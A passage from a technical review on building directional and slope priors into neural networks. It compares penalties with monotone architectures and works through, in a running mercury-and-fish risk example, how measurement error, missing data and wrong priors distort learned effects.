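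In the straight-line case from the beginning, with a slope of 0.4 in the data and 1 in the literature, these weights give a learned slope of about 0.75, and the larger meta-analysis raises it to 0.78. A standard meta-analysis would instead weight each study by its precision, which for similar studies is roughly proportional to the number of participants. The study of 600 people would then get a weight of about 1% against the 50,000 in the literature, and the combined slope would be about 0.99. One can defend giving the local data more weight because they describe the population in which the model will be used. But a fixed formula gives the same weights whether the gap between 0.4 and 1 reflects a real difference between populations or an effect that measurement error has weakened.

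The rule has other odd consequences. The score for the training data counts every input, whether or not it is informative, so adding 36 columns of random numbers to the 600 rows would raise the weight of the data from 0.42 to 0.48. The number of published effects changes the weight even more. With three meta-analyses of 50,000 people each, the weight of the data falls to 0.19, although each prior concerns a different input and none has become more certain.

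The weights also multiply losses that may not be on the same scale. For a yes-or-no outcome, the usual prediction loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. SEANN's penalty for odds ratios is a squared difference between probabilities. When the true risk is near 0.24, a small error in the predicted risk adds about 2.7 times as much to the average cross-entropy as a discrepancy of the same size adds to the penalty. Equal weights would then favour the data over the known effect, and the imbalance is larger for rarer outcomes.

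## Network structures that guarantee a direction or a slope

Researchers who cannot accept the violations that a penalty leaves can use a hard constraint instead, and several network structures provide one.

### Non-negative weights

A standard network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve called the activation function. ReLU and tanh are two popular activation functions that never decrease as the total increases. ReLU turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so $\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

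If none of the weights are negative, the output of such a network cannot fall when an input rises. Bahmani (2026), in *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling*, proves this layer by layer:

1. Take two lists of inputs, $x$ and $x'$, where every entry of $x'$ is at least as large as the same entry of $x$.
2. Each neuron in the first layer adds up its inputs with non-negative weights, so its total is at least as large for $x'$.
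3. The activation function never falls, so the neuron's output is also at least as large for $x'$.
4. The next layer therefore receives inputs that are all at least as large, and the same argument applies to it, and so on up to the prediction.

A network with two neurons and one input, mercury ($m$), shows this in numbers:

$$f(m)=0.5\cdot\text{ReLU}(m+0.5)+0.25\cdot\text{ReLU}(2m-1)$$

For mercury levels of 0, 1 and 2, the predictions are 0.25, 1 and 2. If the weight of 0.25 becomes −0.5, the predictions become 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25, so a single negative weight can reverse the effect.

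To keep the weights non-negative during training, Bahmani lets gradient descent adjust unrestricted numbers and uses their squares as the weights. When the prediction should fall as an input such as fish rises, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, flip the sign of that input. The prediction then never falls as the flipped input rises, which means it never rises as fish rises.

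Only the weights on paths from mercury to the prediction have to be non-negative. An input without a prior, such as stress, can have first-layer weights of any sign, because its contribution to each neuron there stays constant when only mercury changes. For full flexibility, the inputs without priors can first go through an ordinary network of their own, whose outputs then enter the first layer.

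### What the plain version cannot represent

With ReLU, non-negative weights force the whole network to be convex as well as non-decreasing. A convex curve can get steeper or keep its slope, but it never flattens out. ReLU is convex, and the network stays convex because adding convex curves with non-negative weights, or applying ReLU to one, gives another convex curve. The network can represent deaths that climb once air pollution passes a threshold, but not side effects that level off at high doses, and adding neurons does not help.

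In *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, Tan (2026) measured this limit on artificial data in which risk depended on the logarithm of past exposures, a curve that flattens. With the learned and true curves both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the typical error of the learned curve was 0.244 with ReLU and 0.036 with tanh. The ReLU curve still had a correlation of 0.94 with the true one, so the correlation alone would have suggested a good fit.

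Some scientific theories require a function to be convex. *Polyconvex anisotropic hyperelasticity via group symmetrization* (2026), a paper on elastic materials, uses non-negative weights to make functions both convex and monotone.

Using tanh removes the convexity but bounds the predictions, because each neuron's output stays between −1 and 1. The predictions therefore flatten out beyond the data. Sartor and colleagues add that bounded activation functions slow down training, because gradients shrink toward zero where the curve is flat.

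A network design is a universal approximator of monotone functions if, for any continuous monotone function on a bounded range and any tolerance, some network of that design stays within the tolerance. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) shows that four layers are enough to achieve this if every neuron is an on-off switch, although a monotone network can need many more neurons than an unconstrained one. Switches have no useful gradient, so later designs use other activation functions.

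The constrained monotonic networks of 2023 combine ReLU with its mirror image, $-\text{ReLU}(-z)=\min(0,z)$, which flattens where ReLU steepens. As Sartor and colleagues describe them, each layer divides its neurons among ReLU, the mirror image and a bounded curve, and researchers have to choose the division in advance. Sartor and colleagues prove that the bounded curve is unnecessary if the layers alternate between ReLU and its mirror image. Two such layers can form a step:

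$$\text{ReLU}\bigl(\min(0,\ az-0.5)+1\bigr)$$

This step is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, with a ramp of width $1/a$ between them. A network with four layers can combine such steps to fit any monotone function.

### Other ways to guarantee a direction

*Monotonic Networks* (Sill, 1997) uses maxima and minima instead of activation functions. Its min-max network calculates groups of linear formulas with non-negative weights, takes the largest value in each group, and outputs the smallest of these. A maximum lets the curve steepen and a minimum lets it flatten. For example, $\min(2m,\ 0.5m+1.5)$ has a slope of 2 up to $m=1$ and 0.5 after that. Sill proved that these networks are universal approximators of continuous, differentiable monotone functions. But only one formula determines each prediction, so the others have a gradient of zero, and training often gets stuck. *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic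 Networks* (2024) uses smooth versions of the maxima and minima to fix this.

A lattice stores a prediction at every point of a grid and interpolates between them. With mercury and fish each at 0 or 1, the grid has four points. The prediction never falls as mercury rises if, at both levels of fish, the stored value at mercury 1 is at least as high as the value at mercury 0. If the stored values are not restricted in the fish direction, the prediction can rise or fall with fish. A finer grid can approximate any continuous monotone function, but with 20 inputs, even a grid with two levels per input has over a million points.

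Another design, from 2019, learns the slope and integrates it:

$$f(m,z)=c(z)+\int_0^m s(t,z)\,dt,\qquad s>0$$

Here $z$ is the free inputs, and $c$ and $s$ are ordinary networks, except that the output of $s$ must be positive. This form can approximate any smooth monotone function. But computers approximate the integral, and Tan notes that with several inputs the guarantee holds only up to the error in that approximation.

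Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, start with a network $g$ whose slope with respect to every input lies between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. Such a limit on steepness is called a Lipschitz bound, and they enforce it by limiting the size of the weights in each layer. They then add a linear term for the inputs in the set $I$ that should have a rising effect:

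$$f(x)=g(x)+\lambda\sum_{i\in I}x_i$$

For these inputs, the slope of $f$ lies between 0 and $2\lambda$. The free inputs get no linear term, so their slopes can be negative. A later paper, *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023), explains why each slope needs its own limit. If the limit applied to the length of the gradient vector instead, $f$ could not have zero slope in two of these inputs at once, because $g$ would need a slope of $-\lambda$ in both. With separate limits and a suitable activation function, the design can approximate every monotone function whose slopes do not exceed $2\lambda$.

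If $\lambda$ is too small, the network cannot learn the true effect. In the mercury example, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 allows slopes of up to 1 for mercury and, with the linear term subtracted, down to −1 for fish, so the network could not learn the true fish effect of −2.

The same construction can guarantee that a slope stays within a range. If a meta-analysis reports an odds ratio between 1.3 and 1.7 per unit, and the network predicts the log-odds, the slope should lie between about 0.26 and 0.53. A linear term with a slope of 0.40, plus a network $g$ whose slope for that input stays within 0.13 of zero, keeps every person's odds ratio inside the interval. Kitouni and colleagues point out that rescaling an input changes its slope limit, so each input can have a different limit.

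*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) adapts a kind of network that learns a separate curve for every connection. Each curve is a spline, a smooth curve controlled by a row of coefficients, and it rises if the coefficients do. The first coefficient is unrestricted, and each later one equals its predecessor plus $e^\omega$, where $\omega$ can be any number. Since $e^\omega$ is always positive, the coefficients stay in increasing order throughout training. An earlier version, MonoKAN, had to correct its parameters during training to keep them in the permitted set. The 2026 paper's main theorem is about networks that turn inputs into features for grouping similar cases. A monotone network can reproduce such a network's groups with at most twice as many features, because each feature that both rises and falls can be split into a rising part and a falling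 part.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) introduces max-monotone networks, which help prove that systems such as power grids never enter an unsafe state. They resemble min-max networks, but each group's maximum passes through a small monotone network before the final minimum. One group takes the largest input. This keeps the design practical for very large systems, including one with 13,659 variables.

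| Design | Source of the guarantee | Monotone functions it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights with ReLU | Every layer preserves order | Only convex ones |
| Non-negative weights with tanh | Every layer preserves order | Any on a bounded range, but flat far outside it |
| ReLU alternating with its mirror image | Every layer preserves order | Any on a bounded range |
| Min-max network | Maxima and minima of rising formulas | Any continuous, differentiable one |
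| Lattice | Stored values in the right order | Any continuous one, with a fine enough grid |
| Integration | Positive slope | Any smooth one, up to numerical error |
| Lipschitz bound plus linear term | Linear term outweighs the steepest fall | Any with slopes up to $2\lambda$ |
| Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold network | Ordered coefficients and positive weights | Not limited to convex ones |
| Max-monotone network | Maxima and minima of rising functions | Any continuous, bounded one with bounded slopes |

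### Additive networks

An additive network gives each input its own function and adds up the results:

$$f(x)=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_p(x_p)$$

The learned effect of $x_1$ depends only on $f_1$, so researchers can constrain $f_1$ and leave the other functions flexible. In *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, Park, Kong and colleagues (2025) built each function from S-shaped steps and made it monotone by requiring all its steps to go in the same direction. They tested this on celebrity photographs, predicting whether the person was male from attributes such as "no beard" and "wearing lipstick". Without the constraint, the network could learn that these two attributes made a person more likely to be male. The constrained network had the expected effects and similar accuracy.

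A slope prior is even simpler to impose. For mercury, with a known slope $v$, the model is

$$f=v\cdot\text{mercury}+h(\text{fish},\ \text{stress},\ \text{BMI})$$

where $h$ is an ordinary network that does not receive mercury. With squared error, training this model is the same as subtracting $v\cdot\text{mercury}$ from every recorded risk and training $h$ on what remains. If the model predicts the logarithm of the odds, everybody's odds ratio for mercury is exactly $e^v$. Unlike SEANN's penalty, this requires no step size or penalty weight.

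The price is that mercury's effect must be the same for everybody. Adding a function of two inputs, $f_{12}(x_1,x_2)$, lifts this restriction but weakens the guarantee. Park and colleagues give an example of one function written in two ways:

$$x_1+x_2+x_1x_2\;=\;-x_1+x_2+x_1(x_2+2)$$

The separate function for $x_1$ rises on the left and falls on the right, although the predictions are identical. The learned effect of $x_1$ has a slope of $1+x_2$, which is negative whenever $x_2$ is below −1. Park and colleagues make the separate functions unique by requiring each to average zero over each of its inputs. But $f_1$ then describes an average effect, much like partial dependence, so constraining it still allows wrong effects for individuals.

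### Hard and soft constraints compared

Tan compared the two approaches on artificial exposure histories in which more exposure never lowered the risk. In each of 128,724 pairs, one history had higher exposures than the other. Networks with a built-in direction never gave the higher-exposure history a lower score. Unconstrained networks did so in about 40% of pairs, and networks trained with a penalty weight of 1 did so in about 35%. Many of the pairs came from deliberate searches for violations, and a heavier penalty would have prevented more violations.

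Penalties and monotone structures differ most where there are no data, because a penalty acts near the points at which the method checks it, while a monotone structure applies everywhere. In an example from Nolte and colleagues, the monotone network's output never fell beyond the edge of the data, even when the last noisy points trended downward. But guaranteeing the direction of an effect does not determine its size. Beyond the data, one monotone network may flatten while another keeps climbing, and both satisfy the prior. A fixed slope does determine the size of the effect there, but it is right only if the true relation stays linear.

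The advantage of penalties is that contrary data can override them, while a fixed slope stays the same however much data there is. A hard directional constraint can also prevent the network from learning the best slope for prediction. When the fish column is missing and the best slope for predicting risk from mercury is −0.6, a network whose predicted risk cannot fall as mercury rises learns a slope of zero, which also differs from the true effect of 1.

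Sometimes a constraint is meant to stop a network from following a pattern in its training data. Kitouni and colleagues built their network to select which particle collisions to keep at the Large Hadron Collider. The particles of interest travel a short distance before they decay, but in the training data the longest distances came mostly from background events. An unconstrained network therefore learned to reject events with the longest distances, which was the most accurate choice for known particles. Physicists wanted to keep these events because an unexpectedly long-lived particle could be a discovery, so they required the network's score to rise with distance.

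Another approach is to train a network with a penalty for violations and then prove that none remain. Nolte and colleagues describe a method that raises the penalty weight until the network passes this check, but the check can be prohibitively slow for large networks.

### Errors and gaps in the recorded inputs

All these guarantees apply to the recorded inputs. If a person's recorded mercury rises and the other recorded inputs stay the same, the predicted risk cannot fall, but it can still be lower for someone who truly has more mercury. Suppose the measurement error is normally distributed and has half the variance of true mercury levels. Two people whose true levels differ by one standard deviation of those levels will then have their recorded levels in the wrong order about 16% of the time. In those cases, if the two people are otherwise alike, a monotone network cannot give the person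 with more mercury the higher risk.

Filling in missing values preserves the guarantee if the filled-in values never fall when a recorded value rises. Tan tested three methods that meet this condition, which fill in zero, the mean or the last recorded value. The monotone networks had no violations with any method, but their predictions got worse. With 30% of values missing completely at random, the c-statistic fell by 0.012 from 0.854 when Tan filled in the last recorded value, and by 0.021 when Tan filled in zeros.

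Estimating a missing value from other inputs can change how those inputs affect the prediction. If an analyst fills in mercury as 0.8 times fish intake, each extra unit of fish also adds 0.8 units to the mercury estimate. A network with the correct slopes of 1 for mercury and −2 for fish then lowers the predicted risk by 1.2 instead of 2. The network still satisfies its slope prior for fish, but the imputation and network together do not.

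Error in one input can also make a correct prior about another input conflict with the data. Suppose recorded fish intake contains random error with the same variance as true intake. Recorded intake then accounts for only part of the benefit of fish, and the best linear prediction attributes some of the rest to mercury. This gives mercury a slope of about −0.18, although its true effect is 1. A hard directional constraint would set the slope to zero, which is closer to the truth but predicts slightly worse from equally noisy data.

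## What statistical theory predicts for noisy and missing inputs

Linear models are simple enough that statisticians can work out exactly how flawed data change a learned effect and when a correct prior helps. Random error in a numerical outcome makes estimates scatter around the right value, but error in an input shifts them toward a wrong value, and collecting more data does not correct the shift.

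### A correct prior against outcome noise

If a researcher estimates a slope from many separate samples with noisy outcomes, the standard deviation of the estimates is the standard error. Their mean squared error is their average squared distance from the true slope. It equals their variance plus the square of their bias, which is the gap between their average and the true slope. Ting (2024) shows in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values* that outcome noise adds variance but no bias, and that the variance of a linear slope estimate is inversely proportional to the number of examples.

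A correct directional prior removes part of this variance. If the true slope is positive, zero is closer to it than any negative estimate, so replacing negative estimates by zero always helps. Positive estimates stay as they are. For normally distributed estimates and a true slope of $t$ standard errors, the mean squared error shrinks to this fraction of its original size:

$$\Phi(t)-t\,\varphi(t)+t^2\,\Phi(-t)$$

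Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and $\varphi(t)$ is the height of the bell curve at $t$.

| True slope, in standard errors | Share of samples with a negative estimate | Reduction in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 16% | 24% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.25% |

The standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, so nine times as much data turns a slope of one standard error into a slope of three standard errors, and nearly all of the benefit disappears. This fits the results of *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* (Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich, 2005), which built directional priors into Bayesian networks, models made of tables of conditional probabilities. Accuracy improved most with very small training sets, such as those with fewer than ten examples.

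A correct slope prior can reduce error much more. Fixing the slope at its true value eliminates its error, and a penalty that pulls the estimate halfway to the true value cuts the mean squared error by 75% at any sample size. The prior also helps when inputs are correlated. In the mercury and fish example, the correlation of 0.8 makes the two effects hard to separate, but knowing the fish slope reduces the variance of the estimated mercury slope by 64%.

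Yes-or-no outcomes are an exception to the rule that outcome noise causes no bias. If a clerk records a random 10% of diagnoses the wrong way round, a true risk of $p$ appears as $0.1+0.8p$. A rise in risk from 0.20 to 0.40 looks like a rise from 0.26 to 0.42. The noise shrinks the apparent effect but doesn't change its direction, so a directional prior stays correct, but more data will not correct the size.

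### How quickly monotone and linear fits improve

A directional prior also helps when the effect is a curve of unknown shape. The standard method for one input is isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing values closest to the recorded outcomes. Suppose four people, in order of increasing mercury, have risks of 1, 3, 2 and 5. Isotonic regression averages the two risks that are in the wrong order and leaves the others unchanged, which gives 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 5. With more data the fit becomes a staircase, and the height of each step is the average outcome of a group of people with neighbouring mercury levels.

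Guntuboyina and Sen (2017), in *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression*, review how accurate this staircase is. For $n$ examples, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a true curve that rises by $V$ in total, the mean squared error is at most

$$C\left(\frac{\sigma^2V}{n}\right)^{2/3}+C\,\frac{\sigma^2\log(en)}{n}$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the data. The first term usually dominates, so eight times as much data cuts the bound to about a quarter. For a straight line, eight times as much data cuts the error to an eighth. If the true curve is flat, $V$ is zero and only the second term remains, which falls almost as fast as the error of a straight line. The blocks are then long, and averaging over many people removes most of the noise. *On risk bounds in isotonic and other shape restricted regression problems* (2013) also proves lower bounds, which make this range of rates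 a benchmark for any method.

Without a prior or any assumption that the curve is smooth, the closest fit to the data is the recorded outcomes themselves, and its error stays at $\sigma^2$ for any sample size. Knowing just the direction of the effect is therefore valuable. But networks tend to learn fairly smooth curves even without a prior, so they gain less from knowing the direction than this comparison suggests.

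The direction of the effects also becomes less informative as inputs are added. A rule that risk rises with every input can rank two people only if one is at least as high on all the inputs. If the inputs are independent, the rule can rank half of all pairs when there are two inputs, one pair in 8 when there are four, and one in 512 when there are ten. *Isotonic regression in general dimensions* (2017) gives an error bound for $d$ inputs and $n$ observations that shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/d}$ when the true function is flat. With four inputs, reducing that bound tenfold takes about a hundred times as much data.

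### How error in an input flattens its slope

Let $x$ be the true value of an input, $\beta$ its true slope, and $w=x+u$ the recorded value, where $u$ is an independent random error. The slope of a fitted line is the covariance of input and outcome divided by the variance of the input. The error leaves the covariance unchanged but adds to the variance, so with unlimited data the fitted slope is

$$b=\beta\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(x)}{\text{Var}(x)+\text{Var}(u)}$$

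Statisticians call this flattening "attenuation" or "regression dilution". It occurs because people with very high recorded values tend to have positive errors, so their true values, and hence their outcomes, are less extreme than the records suggest. In the simulations by Thiébaut and colleagues, the error had half the variance of the true exposure, which would reduce a linear slope by a third.

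The formula does not include the sample size. van Smeden, Lash and Groenwold (2020), in *Reflection on modern methods*, list the belief that large samples compensate for measurement error as the first of five myths. *Random measurement error and regression dilution bias* describes estimates from large samples as "more precisely wrong", because the confidence interval narrows around the wrong value.

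Neural networks have the same problem. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, Ting (2025) trained a network with two layers of 64 neurons on 1,000 examples of $y=2x$ with noisy inputs. When the error was as large as the spread of the true inputs, the predictions covered only about half of the true range, as the formula implies for a straight line. With an error a third as large, they covered about 90%. Ting also tried a range of penalties on large weights, a common remedy for overfitting, but none changed the result.

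Error in an input weakens curved effects more than linear ones. In Ting's earlier paper, an error a tenth as large as the spread of the input reduced a linear coefficient by about 1%, a quadratic one by 4% and a cubic one by nearly 8%. Constraining the effect's overall direction doesn't restore the lost curvature, because a flattened curve can still rise everywhere.

### How the error spreads to correlated inputs

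When a model has several inputs, error in one can bias the estimated effects of the others. Keogh and White (2014) note in *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* that the bias can then go in any direction, even in a linear model.

The mercury and fish example shows how this happens. Suppose mercury is free of error and recorded fish intake contains random error with variance $s$. Stress and BMI can be left out, because they are unrelated to the other two inputs. Solving the equations for the best-fitting linear model with unlimited data gives

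$$b_{\text{fish}}=-2k,\qquad b_{\text{mercury}}=1-1.6(1-k),\qquad k=\frac{0.36}{0.36+s}$$

The number 0.36 is the variance of fish intake among people with the same mercury level. The model can learn the separate effect of fish only from this remaining variation, so a moderate error in measured fish intake makes it miss much of that effect. The missed part shows up in the mercury slope, because people with more mercury tend to eat more fish.

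| Standard deviation of the error in fish intake | Fitted mercury slope | Fitted fish slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | −1.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | −1.18 |
| 0.75 | 0.02 | −0.78 |
| 1 | −0.18 | −0.53 |

Guimbaud and colleagues used an error with a standard deviation of 0.75 in one of their experiments. If fish were unrelated to mercury, this error would flatten the fish slope only to −1.28. Because the two are correlated, the slope shrinks to −0.78 and the estimated harm from mercury nearly disappears. Above a standard deviation of about 0.77 (a variance of 0.6), mercury looks protective. A flexible network would learn the same slopes, because the inputs and errors in this example are normally distributed, which makes the best possible prediction a linear formula.

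Fixing the fish slope at its true value of −2 returns the mercury slope to exactly 1. The model then uses mercury to predict the recorded risk plus twice the recorded fish intake. True fish intake cancels out, leaving the mercury effect plus twice the measurement error. The error doesn't bias the slope because it is unrelated to mercury.

Fixing the mercury slope at its correct value of 1 only partly corrects the fish slope, which is −1.28 instead of −2. A correct prior about the badly measured input corrects both effects, whereas a correct prior about the accurately measured input corrects its own effect and only part of the error in the other.

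### The right effect and the best prediction

Restoring the true slopes does not necessarily improve predictions. The next table compares several models trained with an error of 0.75 in fish intake. The clean test uses true fish intake, and the noisy test uses recorded intake with as much error as the training data. The recorded risks contain no noise, so a perfect model would have zero error.

| Model | Mercury slope | Fish slope | Mean squared error, clean test | Mean squared error, noisy test |
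|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.02 | −0.78 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Mercury slope fixed at 1 | 1 | −1.28 | 0.52 | 1.44 |
| Penalty on the fish slope, weight 1 | 0.53 | −1.41 | 0.12 | 1.25 |
| Fish slope fixed at −2 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Always predict the mean | 0 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The model with the true slopes predicts perfectly on the clean test, but on the noisy test it is less accurate than predicting the same risk for everybody. Its fish slope of −2 doubles every error in recorded intake, so the error variance of 0.5625 becomes a prediction error of $4\times0.5625=2.25$. The unconstrained model has the wrong effects, but it relies less on the unreliable input.

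With unlimited data, the unconstrained model already has the lowest possible error in the noisy test, so no prior can improve on it. In a small sample, a prior could still help by reducing variance. But with 600 examples, chance adds only about 0.003 to the error of an unconstrained linear model, while fixing the fish slope adds 1.37. A large network varies more from sample to sample than a linear model does, so a prior could reduce its variance more, but the prior would still have to remove more error than it adds. If the penalty weight were chosen on plentiful validation data with the same noise, it would be set to zero, as with the missing fish column.

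Carroll, Delaigle and Hall explain in *Nonparametric Prediction in Measurement Error Models* that if future inputs will have the same kind of error as the training data, an ordinary fit to the recorded values already estimates the right quantity for prediction, so correcting for the error is rarely necessary. Recovering the curve that relates the outcome to the error-free inputs is a different problem, and without further assumptions even the best methods converge very slowly.

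The predictions also have the wrong spread whenever the quality of the inputs changes. The calibration slope should be 1. In the example, it is 0.44 for the model with the true slopes on noisy inputs, so the predictions are too extreme, and 1.59 for the unconstrained model on clean inputs, so the predictions are too close to the average. Luijken and colleagues found the same pattern in logistic models when measurements became noisier or cleaner after training.

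It is possible to have both the right effects and good predictions, but this takes knowledge of the measurement error as well as of the effect. Keogh and White describe regression calibration, which replaces each recorded value by the expected true value given everything on record. Here, the expected fish intake is about 0.49 times mercury plus 0.39 times recorded fish intake. Putting this estimate into the true formula gives

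$$\text{mercury}-2\,(0.49\cdot\text{mercury}+0.39\cdot\text{recorded fish})\approx0.02\cdot\text{mercury}-0.78\cdot\text{recorded fish}$$

This is the unconstrained model. The right effects, applied to a sensible estimate of the true intake, therefore give the best predictions on the noisy test as well. Researchers can learn the size of the error by measuring some people twice. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* notes that the corrected estimates vary more from sample to sample.

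Ting's 2025 paper extends this idea to neural networks with a method called LatentNN. It estimates the true value of every input while fitting the network, and penalizes estimates that are far from the recorded values. The method requires knowing the sizes of the input and outcome errors but no prior about the effect. It recovered the true slope of 2 even when the error was as large as the spread of the inputs. With three correlated inputs and that much error, it recovered only about 70% of the range of the outcome, compared with about 20% for a standard network.

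Ting counts this as a correction of the predictions too, because the corrected model no longer underestimates high values. But with inputs that noisy, a slope of 2 gives about the same mean squared error as always predicting the mean, and the uncorrected network has half that error. The two criteria average over different groups. The uncorrected predictions are too high or too low on average among stars with the same true value, which is the group that matters to an astronomer studying extreme stars, but they are right on average among stars with the same recorded input. The second average is the relevant one for a doctor with one noisy reading, who doesn't know the patient's true value.

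### Filling gaps with the mean

Missing values harm a model in a different way. If a model has only one input and its values are missing completely at random, mean imputation does not change the slope, because the people with missing values are all assigned the average input and have, on average, the average outcome.

With correlated inputs, this protection fails. Suppose a heavy fish eater did not answer the question on diet. Mean imputation gives this person an average fish intake, but the mercury level is still high and the risk is still low, so the model credits mercury with some of the benefit of fish. If each input is missing independently for a share $p$ of people, and $q=1-p$, the best linear fit with unlimited data has the slopes

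$$b_{\text{mercury}}=\frac{0.96q-0.6}{1-0.64q^2},\qquad b_{\text{fish}}=\frac{0.48q-1.2}{1-0.64q^2}$$

| Share missing in each input | Mercury slope | Fish slope | Mercury slope if the fish slope is fixed at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.19 | −1.31 | 0.6 |
| 50% | −0.14 | −1.14 | 0.2 |

The mercury slope changes sign when 37.5% of fish intake values are missing. A correct prior about fish fully restores the mercury slope under random measurement error, but only partly restores it when missing values are replaced with the average. Filling in the average creates larger errors for people who eat unusually large or small amounts of fish, and those people also tend to have unusual mercury levels. The error is therefore related to mercury, and setting the fish slope to its correct value cannot remove it.

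Here, complete records correspond to the clean test and incomplete records to the noisy test. With half of the values missing, a model with both true slopes has an error of 0 on complete records and 1.70 on records with the same gaps and mean imputation. The unconstrained linear model has errors of 0.47 and 1.07. With 25% missing, the errors on incomplete records are 1.05 with the true slopes and 0.70 for the unconstrained model. On incomplete records, the true slopes again give a larger error than the unconstrained model, though the gap is smaller than it was with measurement error, and the error is still lower than that of predicting the mean.

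Much of this damage comes from the mean imputation. Dropping every incomplete record would leave both slopes correct, because the gaps are random. But with half of each input's values missing, it would keep only 150 of 600 people. It is better to fill each gap with the value expected from the person's other input, for example 0.8 times mercury when fish intake is missing. With gaps filled this way, the true slopes also give the best predictions, with errors of 0.45 at 25% missing and 0.90 at 50%. A flexible network that also receives a marker for each missing value could learn equally good predictions from mean-imputed data, because it can use a separate formula for each pattern of gaps.

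The exact slopes would differ for the yes-or-no outcome on which Guimbaud and colleagues tested mean imputation.

### What a directional prior can repair

A directional prior has no effect when the unconstrained fit already satisfies it. With an error of 0.75 in fish intake, the mercury slope falls from 1 to 0.02 but stays positive, so requiring it to be non-negative changes nothing. The same is true at 25% missing, where the slope is 0.19. In both cases, the constrained model would pass every check of its direction but miss most of the harm from mercury.

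Once the slope's sign has changed, the prior sets the slope to zero, as in the earlier example of fish intake recorded with an error of standard deviation 1. This happens because the prediction error of a linear model is a bowl-shaped function of its slopes. If its lowest point is at a negative mercury slope, the lowest point that the prior permits is at the boundary, where the mercury slope is zero. At 50% missing, the prior therefore moves the mercury slope from −0.14 to 0, although the true slope is 1.

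In the example with measurement error, this partial repair lowers the error on the clean test from 0.78 to 0.72 but raises it on the noisy test from 1.06 to 1.08. Fixing the fish slope changes both errors much more, so a directional prior is safer for predicting from flawed inputs but less useful for learning the effect.

Measurement error sometimes makes an estimated effect too large, and a directional prior cannot detect that. If fish were harmful, with a slope of 2 instead of −2, the same error of 0.75 would nearly double the estimated mercury slope, from 1 to 1.98. Van Smeden and colleagues note that, in general, error in a confounder can bias another effect toward zero or away from it.

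Altendorf and colleagues noticed the move to zero in their own method: when the data contradicted the stated direction, the best permitted model showed no effect of the input. They called it debatable whether anyone would want that. They thought the proper solution was a soft prior that the data could update, but for computational reasons they instead required every effect to have at least a minimum size. In the mercury example, a minimum slope of 0.5 would raise the fitted slope from 0.02 to 0.5. But setting such a minimum requires some knowledge of the effect's size as well as its direction, and the consequences of a wrong minimum depend on how far it is from the truth.

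## How much a wrong prior can cost in theory

If a prior specifies only the direction of an input's effect, a model can satisfy it by ignoring the input, which limits how much accuracy the model can lose when the prior is wrong. A model can't satisfy a prior on the slope this way, so the loss from a wrong slope has no such limit.

### A ceiling for wrong directions

Kriuk proves this by comparing the best unconstrained model, the best model that satisfies a directional prior and the best model that doesn't use the constrained inputs at all. The ablation gap is how much worse the model without those inputs is than the unconstrained one. The proof takes three steps:

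1. A model that ignores an input makes the same prediction at every value of it. The prediction never falls as the input rises, and it never rises either, so the model satisfies both a rising and a falling prior.
2. The models that ignore the input are therefore a subset of those that satisfy the prior, which are a subset of all models. The best model in a set is at least as good as the best model in any subset of it.
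3. Writing $R$ for the lowest error that each set can achieve gives

$$R_{\text{all}}\le R_{\text{prior}}\le R_{\text{without}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad 0\le \underbrace{R_{\text{prior}}-R_{\text{all}}}_{\text{cost of the prior}}\le\underbrace{R_{\text{without}}-R_{\text{all}}}_{\text{ablation gap}}$$

The proof holds for any measure of error, even if the prior is false. It also covers every other prior that a flat line satisfies, such as convexity or a limit on steepness. Statisticians had already used the ablation gap to measure how much an input matters, for example in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020). Kriuk points out that researchers often calculate both the gap and how much a prior increases error, but do not compare them. Comparing them gives a simple check, because a constrained model should never do worse than a model that leaves out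 the constrained inputs.

The ceiling also applies to a penalty of any weight, provided the penalty is zero for every model that ignores the input. Such a model's total loss is just its prediction error, so the lowest total loss cannot be higher than that. Since penalties are never negative, the prediction error of the model with the lowest total loss cannot be higher either. Monotonicity hints meet the condition because the two members of each pair differ only in the constrained input. DIM does not, because it compares different people and can therefore penalise a network that ignores mercury but uses fish.

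Kriuk gives a small example in which a wrong constraint increases error by the maximum possible amount. The only input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is always the opposite value. An unconstrained model makes no mistakes. A model whose prediction may not fall as the input rises gets at least half of the cases wrong, as does a model that ignores the input.

### A bounded loss and a reversed effect

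In the mercury and fish example, suppose the data are clean but the researcher wrongly believes that fish is harmful, and requires that the predicted risk never fall as fish intake rises. The true slope for fish is −2, so the best slope the constraint allows is 0. The mercury slope then becomes −0.6, the same as when the fish column is missing. A flexible network could not do better, because the true risk falls with fish intake at every level of mercury, and the closest curve that never falls is a flat one.

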